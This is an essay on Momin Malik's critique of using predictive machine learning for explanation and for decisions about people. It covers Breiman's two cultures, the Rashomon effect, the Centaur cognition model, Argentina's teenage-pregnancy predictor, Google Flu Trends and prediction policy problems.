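# Momin Malik on prediction, explanation and the two cultures of statistics and machine learning

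## Malik, Breiman and two ways to use the same model

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers fit many of the same models to data, but often for different purposes. Explanatory modelling means fitting a model to learn about the process that produced the data, usually its causes. Predictive modelling means fitting a model so that its outputs match outcomes in data not used in the fitting, whatever the reason for the match. A model can be good for one purpose and poor for the other, and statisticians have debated for decades how far success at prediction can substitute for explanation. The best-known text in this debate is a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman, who wanted the profession to take prediction much more seriously. In 2020 the data scientist Momin M. Malik posted a paper that is partly a reply. Malik grants that predictive models often work, but he doubts how much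 else their success can show about human society.

Malik came to machine learning from the history of science, the subject of his first degree, at Harvard. He told Grayson and Quin (2018), in *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Momin Malik*, that the degree had left him alert to the places where scientific knowledge could have turned out differently. He then took a master's at the Oxford Internet Institute, followed by a master's in machine learning and a doctorate in societal computing at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote the 2020 paper at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. He now works at the Mayo Clinic, where he studies why medical AI does worse in practice than in development, and how researchers could find that out beforehand.

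Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, breaks the use of machine learning on society into four decisions, which people tend to make without noticing:

1. To use quantitative analysis over qualitative. The researcher then works with proxies, measurable stand-ins for the thing of interest, and gives up on what events mean to the people involved.
2. To use probability models over other mathematics or simulation. These describe the world as fixed entities with properties, and they work through central tendencies, the typical values of groups.
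3. To use predictive models over explanatory ones. The result is unreliable as a source of insight into the system, and sensitive to changes in it.
4. To rely on cross-validation, which estimates accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the existing data and predicting it. The estimate can be too optimistic.

The order matters because problems at one level carry down to the levels below. If the labels in a dataset are bad proxies, a perfectly executed cross-validation gives a good estimate only of how well the model reproduces those proxies. Malik is criticising machine learning used alone, and he does not think the alternatives are better at everything. He considers machine learning with cross-validation very likely the right approach for pre-testing a system that sorts cases by a given scheme. He prefers statistics for understanding quantitatively how the data arose, and experiments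 for strong guarantees that a result will generalise. He disagrees with Breiman about the third decision.

### One regression, two uses

The equation for a linear model is ŷ = Xβ̂. X is a table with a row for each case and a column for each input. β̂ ("beta hat") is the list of coefficients, the estimated weights on the inputs. ŷ ("y hat") is the list of fitted values, the model's output for each case. In ordinary least squares, the analyst picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared gaps between ŷ and the real outcomes y.

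Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes a study of whether a university discriminated by gender in faculty pay. The outcome y was salary, and X held about 25 variables, mostly measures of academic performance such as papers published, with gender as a two-valued column. The purpose of the study was to estimate one entry of β̂, the weight on gender. Suppose the university's finance office uses the same equation to budget for next year's hires. The office needs ŷ to be close to the salaries the university ends up paying, and has no reason to look at the weight on gender.

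Malik draws this distinction in notation he takes from the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess. He calls a regression statistics when the analyst wants the estimated coefficients, β̂, and machine learning when the analyst wants the predicted outcomes, ŷ. Researchers had recently been disputing which field logistic regression, the version for yes–no outcomes, belongs to. For Malik, that depends on the analyst's purpose. In a recorded demonstration, *Computational Approaches III*, he analyses one dataset both ways.

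A linear model can predict well even when its weights are a poor guide to explanation. Suppose two columns of X are nearly identical, say years since the doctorate and years since the first academic job. Weights of 2 and 0 on those columns give almost the same ŷ as weights of 0 and 2, or of 5 and −3. The finance office can use any of the three to predict, but someone who wants to know what a year of seniority is worth has three incompatible answers. Breiman called this multiplicity the "Rashomon effect". The purpose also changes how people fit the model. Regularization, a common technique, adds a penalty for large weights, so that the analyst minimises Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λΣβⱼ² instead of the squared gaps alone. Raising λ shrinks the weights towards zero, which deliberately biases β̂ as an estimate of the true weights but often improves ŷ on new cases.

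Malik sees a different attitude to truth behind each use. In his account, statistics tends toward realism, the view that a true process generates the data and a method is good to the extent that it recovers that process. Efron (2020) gives the standard picture of traditional regression, in which a surface "describes the scientific truths we wish to learn" and the analyst observes only noisy points around it. Malik considers machine learning closer to instrumentalism, the view that a model is a tool and the only question is whether it works. "Learning" in this setting means that performance improves with more data, without implying that the model has found anything true. He exempts the subfield of causal discovery, which does look for causes.

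Under the instrumentalist standard, researchers who can show success on new cases need not settle what a probability is, how uncertain their coefficients are, or even whether the model makes sense. Malik uses astrology as an example. If a model that fitted astronomical data to real-world outcomes had robust success out of sample, then for machine learning "it would be perfectly valid to use". He is not suggesting that such a model exists, but the example represents the standard fairly and shows how little it requires. Someone who had the model could make good forecasts and still have no grounds for thinking that planets affect anybody's life.

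### Breiman's case for prediction

Breiman resigned as an academic probabilist, spent thirteen years as a consultant, and joined the Berkeley statistics department in 1980. There he began reading the leading theoretical journal and found that every article opened by assuming that a particular model had generated the data.

Breiman pictures a box in which inputs x go in one side, outcomes y come out the other, and nature connects them inside. The data modelling culture assumes a model for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression, then estimates its parameters and tests whether it fits. The algorithmic modelling culture leaves the inside unknown. Its members look for any function of x that predicts y accurately on cases they have held back. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which also included many people in other fields.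 Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician who commented on the article in the same issue, thought 2% was much too low, for Stanford at least.

Breiman's central complaint is that when analysts draw conclusions from a fitted model, the conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". If the model is a poor copy of nature, the conclusions may be wrong. In the salary study, the weight on gender passed the conventional 5% test of significance, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. But the test assumes that a linear equation with well-behaved noise produced the salaries, and analysts of the time made little effort to check whether it could have.

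Breiman thought the tests statisticians use to check a model's fit were far too weak. He once simulated a regression in seven dimensions with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Plots of the residuals, the gaps between fitted and actual values, are little help when there are many inputs. William Cleveland, a founder of the method, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that it could not uncover lack of fit in more than four or five dimensions. Two statisticians can therefore fit different models to the same data, find that both pass every check, and publish different accounts of the mechanism. Breiman proposed instead to compare the model's output with nature's output for the same case, using data the analyst had not used to fit the model.

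Breiman could also point to problems that the algorithmic approach had solved. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency was screening thousands of compounds a year for toxicity. Mass spectra, which record the fragments a compound breaks into, were fast and cheap to produce, but the agency could not find or afford enough chemists to read them. Many toxic compounds contain halogens, so it funded a project to detect one of these, chlorine, from the spectrum alone. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure and set aside 5,000 at random as a test. The standard statistical classifiers were hard to adapt to spectra of varying length, so he used a decision tree, a branching sequence of yes–no questions. He drew up 1,500 candidate questions from what chemists knew about the marks chlorine leaves. The tree was 95% accurate on compounds with chlorine and on those without, and nobody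 needed it to be a theory of chemistry. From the mid-1980s a community mostly of young computer scientists, physicists and engineers similarly took up neural networks and trees for speech, image and handwriting recognition, problems for which Breiman thought data models plainly unsuitable.

Breiman still wanted to understand the data. He wrote that he was "not against data models per se", and he advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why. His best evidence that this order works is a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Calling every patient a survivor gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced this only to 17.4%, yet analysts would routinely use its weights to judge which variables matter. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, reached 12.3%. It picked out two variables that the logistic regression had not ranked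 near the top, and either of them alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. Breiman concluded that a model that barely beats a blanket guess deserves little trust about which variables are important. This is a strong argument because data modellers themselves want to know which variables matter, but it assumes that the variables important for predicting death are much the same as those important in the disease.

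### The replies, and Pearl's rereading

David Cox, whose model for survival times was one of Breiman's targets, thought Breiman's portrait of statisticians was partly a caricature. But he accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical black box is sometimes the better choice, such as for short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. In both, the near future resembles the data. Much prediction, Cox went on, concerns quite different conditions. He asked how the British epidemic of variant CJD (the human form of mad cow disease) would progress, and what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. If such a cut has never happened, held-back data can't contain the answer to the X-ray question. Breiman quoted Cox's passage in his rejoinder and added "I agree". When there is too little data for prediction but a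 policy decision to make, he thought it reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, common sense and knowledge of the subject. This is a large concession, and it covers a good part of Malik's argument.

Efron wrote that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers can easily choose favourable examples without meaning to, or put less work into tuning the dull old standard. He also objected that "prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient." The post office will be happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses, but Peter Gregory, the doctor behind the hepatitis study, wanted to understand the disease as well as make predictions. Efron then asked in what sense Breiman's chosen variables were "important". Breiman admitted that the word had no satisfactory theoretical definition and offered an operational one, in which a variable is important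 if deleting it seriously damages accuracy. This defines importance entirely by the effect on ŷ, yet Breiman still held that the more accurate a model is, the more faith one can put in its important variables.

Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, questions the standard to which Breiman held data models, arguing that statisticians do not have to believe their models describe how the data arose. A model describes regularity and variability well enough for a purpose, and the skill lies in looking for ways it fails. Kass's example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, twelve of which either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written. Mosteller and Wallace modelled the frequencies of 165 words, estimated the parameters from 70 papers of known authorship, and then checked how the results would change if their assumptions about the words were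 wrong. The evidence favoured Madison, decisively for ten papers and strongly for the other two. They did not think the probability distributions in their model were exactly right. If Kass is right about good practice, Malik's "realist" label fits textbook statistical theory better than it fits the best working statisticians. The study also crosses the divide Breiman drew between the two cultures, because it uses a data model for classification.

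The computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his mathematics of cause and effect, had read the 2001 article as an attempt to separate descriptions of data from models of the process behind them. He changed his mind after rereading it, as he explains in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (Pearl, 2020). He now thinks that both of Breiman's cultures do descriptive modelling and differ in whether people can interpret their models. Neither culture's models are causal, in his view, although the interpretable ones at least have the potential for a causal reading.

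In Pearl's notation, the difference is between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)). P(salary | 20 papers) is the distribution of salaries among faculty who have published 20 papers. P(salary | do(20 papers)) is the distribution that would follow if an intervention set everyone's count to 20 and changed nothing else directly. A regression on personnel files estimates the first. Pearl says estimating the second requires experimental data or assumptions about such data, which better model fitting cannot replace. Examining β̂ instead of ŷ therefore does not by itself turn a correlation into an explanation. The analyst can interpret β̂ causally only with assumptions that justify doing so. Pearl does partly vindicate Breiman, because an uninterpretable algorithm can safely make the predictions once a causal model has established what to estimate and how to remove bias.

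By then the cultures had shifted. *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, a 2021 commentary by a Cambridge statistician, says the boundary between data and algorithmic models is very blurry, if it exists at all. It guesses that in 2016 the culture with 2% of statisticians was "causal modeling".

### What Malik disputes, and what "prediction" means

Malik accepts more of Breiman than the title of his paper might suggest. He agrees that correlation is enough for some real problems, that statisticians neglected them, and that people outside statistics developed the techniques to solve them. He is willing to read Breiman's "information" from a black box as exploratory insight that can suggest hypotheses. But he does not accept that it gives knowledge of the system, and he thinks Breiman makes that leap in his own list of prediction projects. The list includes "the sources of delay in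 criminal trials". Malik objects that a source is a cause, so this was always a β̂ question, and the Colorado judges who were Breiman's audience understood it as one. He also points out that the promising items on the list, which use mass spectra, radar and sonar, concern physical systems rather than social ones. For related reasons, he doubts later claims that public policy is full of pure prediction problems.

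The division between physical and social problems is a little too simple, because Breiman's list also includes speech and hand-sent Morse code, which people produce. As in the chlorine project, the right answer already exists when the model runs, and somebody can check it. In ordinary English, nobody would call finding out whether a compound contains chlorine a prediction.

The word "prediction" is used for several different achievements. When physicists say that general relativity predicted the bending of light by gravity, they mean that the theory implied something surprising about a situation outside the evidence it grew from, and that failing to observe it would have counted against the theory. Economists in the tradition of Milton Friedman also use the word for what will follow when conditions change. Both senses rely on some account of why things happen. Malik borrows a ranking from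 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who places trend projection and curve fitting among the rudimentary forms of prediction, below those that work through causal links, laws or formal models of the phenomenon. Machine learning is among the rudimentary forms, though Malik allows readers to disregard the term's negative connotation.

Unlike the physicist's forecast, an everyday forecast needs no theory, only a statement made before the event. Breiman had also tried to build a system for making such forecasts. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead, in time to issue warnings. His team had seven years of weather and pollution readings, fitted regressions to the first five, and tested them on the last two. The false-alarm rate was too high and the project failed. The test was honest and useful, but it was entirely retrospective, since all the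 ozone levels it "predicted" had already occurred before anyone computed an error.

Most machine-learning papers report results of this retrospective kind. If the ozone model had passed, the team would have shown that someone using it could have issued good warnings in those two years, which falls short of actually issuing them. Malik quotes the computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello, for whom such results "are not prediction at all!" That is too harsh as a verdict on the method, because failure on held-back data is good reason to reject a model. A pass is harder to interpret. Kass points out that it depends on the assumption that the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data one cares about. He finds this assumption appropriate in many technological, business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones.

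Malik keeps the word "prediction" for convenience, but asks readers to imagine scare quotes around it whenever he discusses statistics or machine learning. He returned to the point in a 2022 talk at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, *A Critical Perspective on Measurement in Digital Trace Data and Machine Learning*. Its abstract describes machine-learning predictions as correlational, post hoc and contingent. Correlational means that they can use any repeatable association, causal or not. Post hoc means that the outcomes had already been recorded. Contingent, judging by the 2020 paper, means that they stay accurate only while the conditions behind the data persist. Malik says that some problems come purely from how people interpret and communicate results, and that stressing these three qualities would help with those. The others, he says, need established statistical frameworks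 or careful study design.

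## Does a model that predicts well explain anything?

Malik argues that predicting well does not make a model explanatory, though he makes an allowance for exploration. Most philosophical accounts require an explanation to identify causes, but a model can predict from an association alone, and several different arrangements of causes can produce the same association.

Suppose that weekly hours of exercise, X, and a health score, Y, are each standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. Exercise may improve health, or good health may make it easier to exercise. Or money may increase both, which would make it a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. In every case, the best linear prediction is ŷ = 0.6x, with a mean squared error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the variables are normally distributed, an analyst cannot work out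 which explanation is true from data on X and Y alone, however much there is. Anyone planning a programme to raise everybody's exercise by one unit needs to know, because the programme would raise the average health score by 0.6 if exercise improves health, but would not change it if health drives exercise or money drives both.

In Malik's view, researchers are still inferring causation from correlation when they assume that the inputs which most improve a model's accuracy must matter in the world, as Breiman did with his random forest for the hepatitis patients. Machine-learning researchers who title their papers "Understanding..." or "Explaining..." may therefore be claiming more than their methods can support.

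### When the false model wins

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) shows that the true model does not always predict best, so a more accurate model is not necessarily closer to the truth. The expected squared error on a new case has three parts: noise that no model can remove, squared bias from giving the model the wrong form, and variance from estimating the weights on a limited sample. The true model has no bias, but it may have more weights to estimate, and each one adds variance. Leaving out a real influence therefore adds bias but reduces variance.

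Shmueli gives the general condition for linear regression. A model that omits q real inputs predicts better than the true one when

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, X₂ contains the omitted inputs, and β₂ contains their true weights. The term I − H₁ removes the part of the omitted inputs that the remaining inputs can reproduce, so the right-hand side measures what the omitted inputs add beyond the remaining ones.

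Suppose an outcome depends on two uncorrelated inputs, each with a mean square of 1. The true weight on the second is 0.3 and the noise variance is 4. With n cases, the left side of the inequality is 4 and the right side is 0.3² × n, or 0.09n. Dividing both sides by n gives the effect on error per prediction, where dropping the second input adds 0.09 in squared bias and removes 4/n in variance.

| Cases | Cost of dropping the input | Saving | Expected error, true model | Expected error, false model |
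|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 4.40 | 4.29 |
| 44 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 4.01 | 4.09 |

The totals include the noise of 4 and assume a model with no intercept. With 20 cases, an analyst who wants good forecasts should leave out the second input, even though its influence is real. If the analyst then assumes that the model that forecasts better is the true one, they will wrongly conclude that the second input does nothing.

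Malik says that false models can beat true ones "even asymptotically", meaning as the sample grows without limit, although the gap then becomes negligible under suitable conditions. Shmueli's text doesn't support this. With fixed weights, the right side of the inequality grows with the sample while the left side doesn't change, and Shmueli lists a small sample among the conditions that favour the false model. In the example, the true model predicts better from 45 cases onwards, and its lead settles near 0.09, not zero. Malik's remark could hold in the special case where the omitted weight shrinks as the sample grows.

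The practical point still holds, because every real sample is finite and some influences are always too weak to be worth estimating. With 10,000 cases and the same noise, it is better to leave out any weight below 0.02. Noisy data and highly correlated inputs also favour the false model, and social data often have both. A large sample also doesn't protect against a theory that is wrong in some other way. Shmueli mentions Ptolemaic astronomy, which sailors kept using for navigation long after astronomers had shown it to be false.

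### Equal accuracy, different stories

Accuracy also may not single out one model, because several can predict about equally well. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) distinguishes two forms of this Rashomon effect. In the first, different kinds of models, such as a logistic regression and a neural network, can be equally accurate on the same data. In the second, a single kind of model can select different variables when the data change slightly. The first form is very common. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, whose study Del Giudice cites, tested 179 classifiers on 121 real datasets, and on the vast majority of them dozens of classifiers were equally or almost equally accurate.

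For the second form, Malik cites an experiment by Mullainathan and Spiess, who drew random subsets of the American Housing Survey and fitted a lasso to each. The lasso is a regression with a penalty of λΣ|βⱼ|, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero, so the remaining variables look like a short list of the ones that matter. The lists differed greatly between subsets, even though the models predicted equally well.

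Suppose the outcome is a home's value, and floor area and number of rooms rise and fall together, like the two measures of seniority in the salary regression. The lasso's penalty discourages keeping both variables, and which one it keeps depends on small chance differences in the sample. An owner who used the result to decide how to raise the home's value would add a partition wall if the lasso kept number of rooms, but build an extension if it kept floor area. Malik adds that the lasso's theoretical guarantees concern finding the best predictor of its type. They do not ensure that it will select causes, which the survey may not have measured.

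Researchers commit what Del Giudice calls the "prediction-explanation fallacy" when they use models optimised for prediction as explanations, without considering what was lost by optimising them. The examples come from brain imaging. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell male from female brains by the shape of the cortex, and it was 97% accurate. They then used its weights to identify where the main differences between the sexes lie. But they had built the classifier on the assumption that only a few features matter, so they could expect a map with a few scattered regions whatever the brains were like. A variable can also look important only because researchers measured it with less error than the others.

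In a less obvious version of the fallacy, researchers treat disagreement between models as a finding about the world. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five classifiers on one set of brain-volume data. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 90%, and the scores that the classifiers gave to the same people had an average correlation of 0.87. But the classifiers relied on different brain regions, which the researchers took as evidence against universal male and female "brain types". Del Giudice replies that accurate classifiers can be expected to rely on different regions whether or not the underlying differences are consistent, though he sees other reasons to reject the two brain types. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues acknowledged the problem and partly revised their analysis in the published version.

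This objection applies to careless critics of prediction as well as its enthusiasts. If the housing models disagree, that shows only that the lasso is a poor tool for finding stable causes of house values, which may still exist.

### District N

Perhaps the only difficulty is that people cannot see inside the models. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its path from inputs to output, and Breiman's favourite example was the decision tree. In the late 1970s he used one to study delay in criminal cases in state courts, using the rest of the trial history to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing. He showed a large tree to an audience of Colorado judges and explained it. One branch split off District N, where cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

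Breiman told the story to praise trees, but Malik thinks it shows the opposite of what Breiman wanted. Saying that District N was dragging its feet implies that it could have moved faster. Testing that would mean estimating the effect of being in District N after allowing for other causes of delay, such as a shortage of resources. Suppose District N was the only district with too few courtrooms. A tree that split on courtrooms would sort the cases exactly as a tree that split on the district would, and produce the same fitted values, but only the split on district would have led the judge to blame colleagues there. The judge may still have been right, but Malik claims that the tree could not show whether this was so.

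The tree had probably adjusted for some other factors, since it had already split the cases on other inputs before that branch. But the algorithm picked those splits only to reduce error, so they may not hold constant everything needed for a fair comparison between districts.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for interpretable models. Many researchers leave the predictive model as a black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model cannot be fully faithful to the first, since otherwise nobody would need the first. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which matches what the model computes. Rudin also worries that people use authority to impose black boxes, and that those affected have no way to argue back.

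Malik accepts this for problems in which causes are not the goal, but he raises a similar objection to interpretability itself. An accurate explanation of the model's calculation does not explain the courts. A listener who does not know the difference may be more misled than if the model had been opaque, and may also feel that they have taken part. A developer may also be tempted to choose the version that looks respectable, such as one that uses postal code instead of race, and present it as a model that ignores race, although postal code may stand in for race almost perfectly.

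Still, Malik thinks interpretable models have one advantage when causes matter. If a judge objects that a branch of the tree makes no causal sense, the modeller can explain that the tree contains only correlations. If the judges then reject the tree, the modeller learns that they needed a causal model. This works only if the modeller gives that explanation, and Breiman, by his own account, did not.

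### Centaur

Shmueli's trade-off is most acute in models with fewer parameters than data points. Very large neural networks can have far more parameters than data points, and Del Giudice notes that such models can often achieve low bias without overfitting. In a sense, such a model may contain the structure of the phenomenon, but in a form too complex to explain much to a human reader.

A psychology model published five years after Malik's paper is a test case for this question. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on records of human choices. The team transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and called the collection Psych-101. They trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in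 each experiment and tested it on the rest.

The measure was the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64%, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did well on tasks outside its training data. For example, Psych-101 includes a learning task told as a story about spaceships, and Centaur predicted choices in a version about magic carpets better than a specialised model did (0.51 compared with 0.61).

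Binz and colleagues are more cautious in their claims about understanding than the word "cognition" in their paper's title suggests. They call a model that predicts behaviour in any domain an important step towards a unified theory of the mind, and leave the theory itself to future research. In a later grant proposal, *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, Binz concedes that Centaur gives limited insight into cognitive processes and is "not explanatory in itself".

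Critics doubt that it is even a step in that direction. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. Existing theories of the mind all rule out certain results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, whereas Centaur's method could presumably fit such data as readily as real data. Binz and colleagues report that the finished model predicted human responses in a set of economic games with 64% accuracy, against 35% for an artificial agent's responses. That result shows that the training data were human, but it does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the method would have fitted almost any data with a pattern in them.

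*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by Bowers and colleagues, adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. Science (2025) reported sceptics' complaints that it could recall far too many digits and react faster than a human can.

Some of the experiments test what Centaur's good fit depends on. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best. When the instructions were deleted, or replaced by an order always to answer J, Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When everything except the past choices was deleted, it did so on two. Its scores fell significantly in every condition, so it does use the full text, but a good part of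 its advantage evidently does not depend on knowing what the task is. Past choices alone help predict the next one, since some people tend to repeat themselves and others to alternate.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point to a related weakness in the scoring. Centaur predicts each choice after seeing the person's real choices up to then. Suppose the better of two options in a game changes halfway through. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will get most of an attentive player's choices right, missing mainly the switch. But if the rule is used to play the game, it never switches. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game using its own past choices, it adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Plain Llama predicted less accurately but adapted more like the simulated learner that served as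 the standard.

In a second game, about when to explore and when to settle, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had run the same game and reported human-like exploration. The two teams summarised the play differently, so their results may be less contradictory than they look, but Centaur's ability to generate human behaviour is clearly less well established than its ability to predict the next choice.

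The Rashomon effect also appears here. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it. These models' fit to human choices was comparable to Centaur's, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. If models trained so differently fit about equally well, the fit cannot show that any one of them works as people do.

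### What prediction can do for a theory

The best reply to Malik is that all this concerns reading explanations out of a predictive model, which can also be used in other ways. Shmueli, whose result strongly supports Malik's case, argues that science needs prediction to develop and test theories. A flexible model sets a benchmark for how predictable something is. If the best theory predicts much less accurately than the model, it is missing something in the data, and if it predicts nearly as well, there may be little left to find. Forecasting models can also hint at what is missing. Shmueli thinks that some models of eBay prices captured competition between bidders, which nobody had measured directly.

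Centaur's makers tried this on a study in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of the participants' strategy. In that description, people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule still missed a good deal of predictable behaviour.

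The team then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. Replacing the tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations brought the score to 71.7, and the new rule can be stated in one sentence. Centaur was useful here because its predictions showed where the simple rule was failing, whether or not it resembles a mind.

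Malik would accept this as exploration that suggests hypotheses. The team adjusted its rule using the same participants' choices, so matching Centaur was not an independent test. Malik also accepts that success on new data can be a good argument for a statistical model's validity, so prediction can do somewhat more than suggest hypotheses. Even then, the worked example above gives reason for care, because with 20 cases the true theory would predict less well than its rival. A stronger test would use prediction in the physicist's sense, which requires a theory first. Researchers would find products for which the weighted rule and its rivals imply different choices, record those predictions, and then recruit new participants.

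## Does accuracy justify judgements and decisions about people?

Judges, lenders and doctors usually want to know what will happen to a particular person, rather than to test a theory. A predictive model gives them a score, but Malik argues that the score describes other people, because it is the central tendency of the recorded outcomes of people with similar attributes. With more data, an analyst can sort people into narrower groups, and Malik thinks that "personalized" medicine amounts to this. The groups can't shrink to one person, because the model could then only restate that person's record.

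### "86% predestined"

Malik uses an example from Argentina to show how badly people can misread these scores. In April 2018, Juan Manuel Urtubey, the governor of Salta province, told a television audience about an artificial intelligence system the province was piloting. He said that with a girl's name and address, one could see five or six years ahead that she was "86% predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". Three weeks earlier, he had said at a Microsoft event that officials needed to go and look for almost 500 girls.

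Suppose the 86% came from 50 girls of the same age and neighbourhood, 43 of whom became pregnant. The analyst then adds another attribute, whether the home has hot water. Of the 25 girls without hot water, 24 became pregnant (96%). Of the 25 with it, 19 did (76%). The percentage for a girl with hot water has dropped from 86% to 76%, although nothing about her has changed. All three percentages are correct for their groups, and a further attribute would give new ones. Calling any of them the girl's own probability assumes that the attributes capture everything relevant about her. Malik quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who does not find that assumption fully realistic.

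A clinic could still use the figures to decide where to offer contraception first, since that decision concerns many girls at once. But "predestined" is wrong even for the group at 96%, where one girl in 25 did not become pregnant.

The real system may not have produced a sound group average either. *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), a critique by an artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires now in the AI Incident Database, examines a technical document that journalists had linked to Urtubey's remarks. The document's author, an employee of Microsoft Argentina, had added artificial cases to the data because pregnancies were the rarer outcome. He made them by copying real cases with small changes, and he did so before dividing the data at random into a training set and a test set. The test set therefore contained near-copies of cases the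 model had been trained on. The laboratory pointed out that a model given only the girls' names could memorise them and look highly accurate on such a test. It concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy.

The laboratory also objected to the data. The survey recorded whether a girl was pregnant or had been before, along with her circumstances at the time. At best, a model could learn from this to detect past and present pregnancies. To forecast a pregnancy five or six years ahead, the province would have needed records from five or six years before the pregnancies in its data. And because many families hide teenage pregnancies or end them in secret, the survey may have counted a larger share of them in some parts of society than in others.

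### Google Flu Trends

A model can also fail after passing a proper test. Google Flu Trends estimated from people's searches how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness, and Malik considers its cross-validation correct. Its developers chose, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some terms matched only because they were popular in winter. The developers removed the obvious ones by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball, but the system was still partly detecting winter instead of flu. When swine flu arrived out of season in 2009, the system missed the pandemic completely.

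Google revised the model that year, and it then began to overestimate flu. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. From August 2011 it was too high in 100 weeks out of 108. Malik blames the correlation with winter, which explains the 2009 failure better than the later ones. Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of the later failures. Google had started suggesting further search terms and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". Changes like these can increase searches about flu without any increase in flu, and data from before the changes could not have revealed the problem.

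A simple projection from the CDC's own reports, which came out about two weeks late, did better than Google's system. The searches were still useful, since combining them with the CDC reports reduced the average error by about a quarter compared with the reports alone.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Officials still have to act on imperfect forecasts, and some economists think they should use far more of them. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), the main statement of this view, compares two decisions about rain. A policymaker considering a rain dance to end a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain.

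If X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the value of doing slightly more of the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the direct benefit of the action. It depends on Y, because an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. For an umbrella this effect is zero, since umbrellas don't affect the weather, so the decision depends only on the prediction ŷ.

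Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation costs about $15,000, and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets little or no benefit. They took 98,090 Medicare patients who had the surgery in 2010, fitted a model to two-thirds of them using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. For the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, the paper's text gives a death rate of 56%, but its table of results gives 43.5%.

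They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients at ordinary risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would live to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. A policymaker might accept that trade, but the forecast cannot show whether it is fair to the patients whose surgery is postponed because of what happened to people like them.

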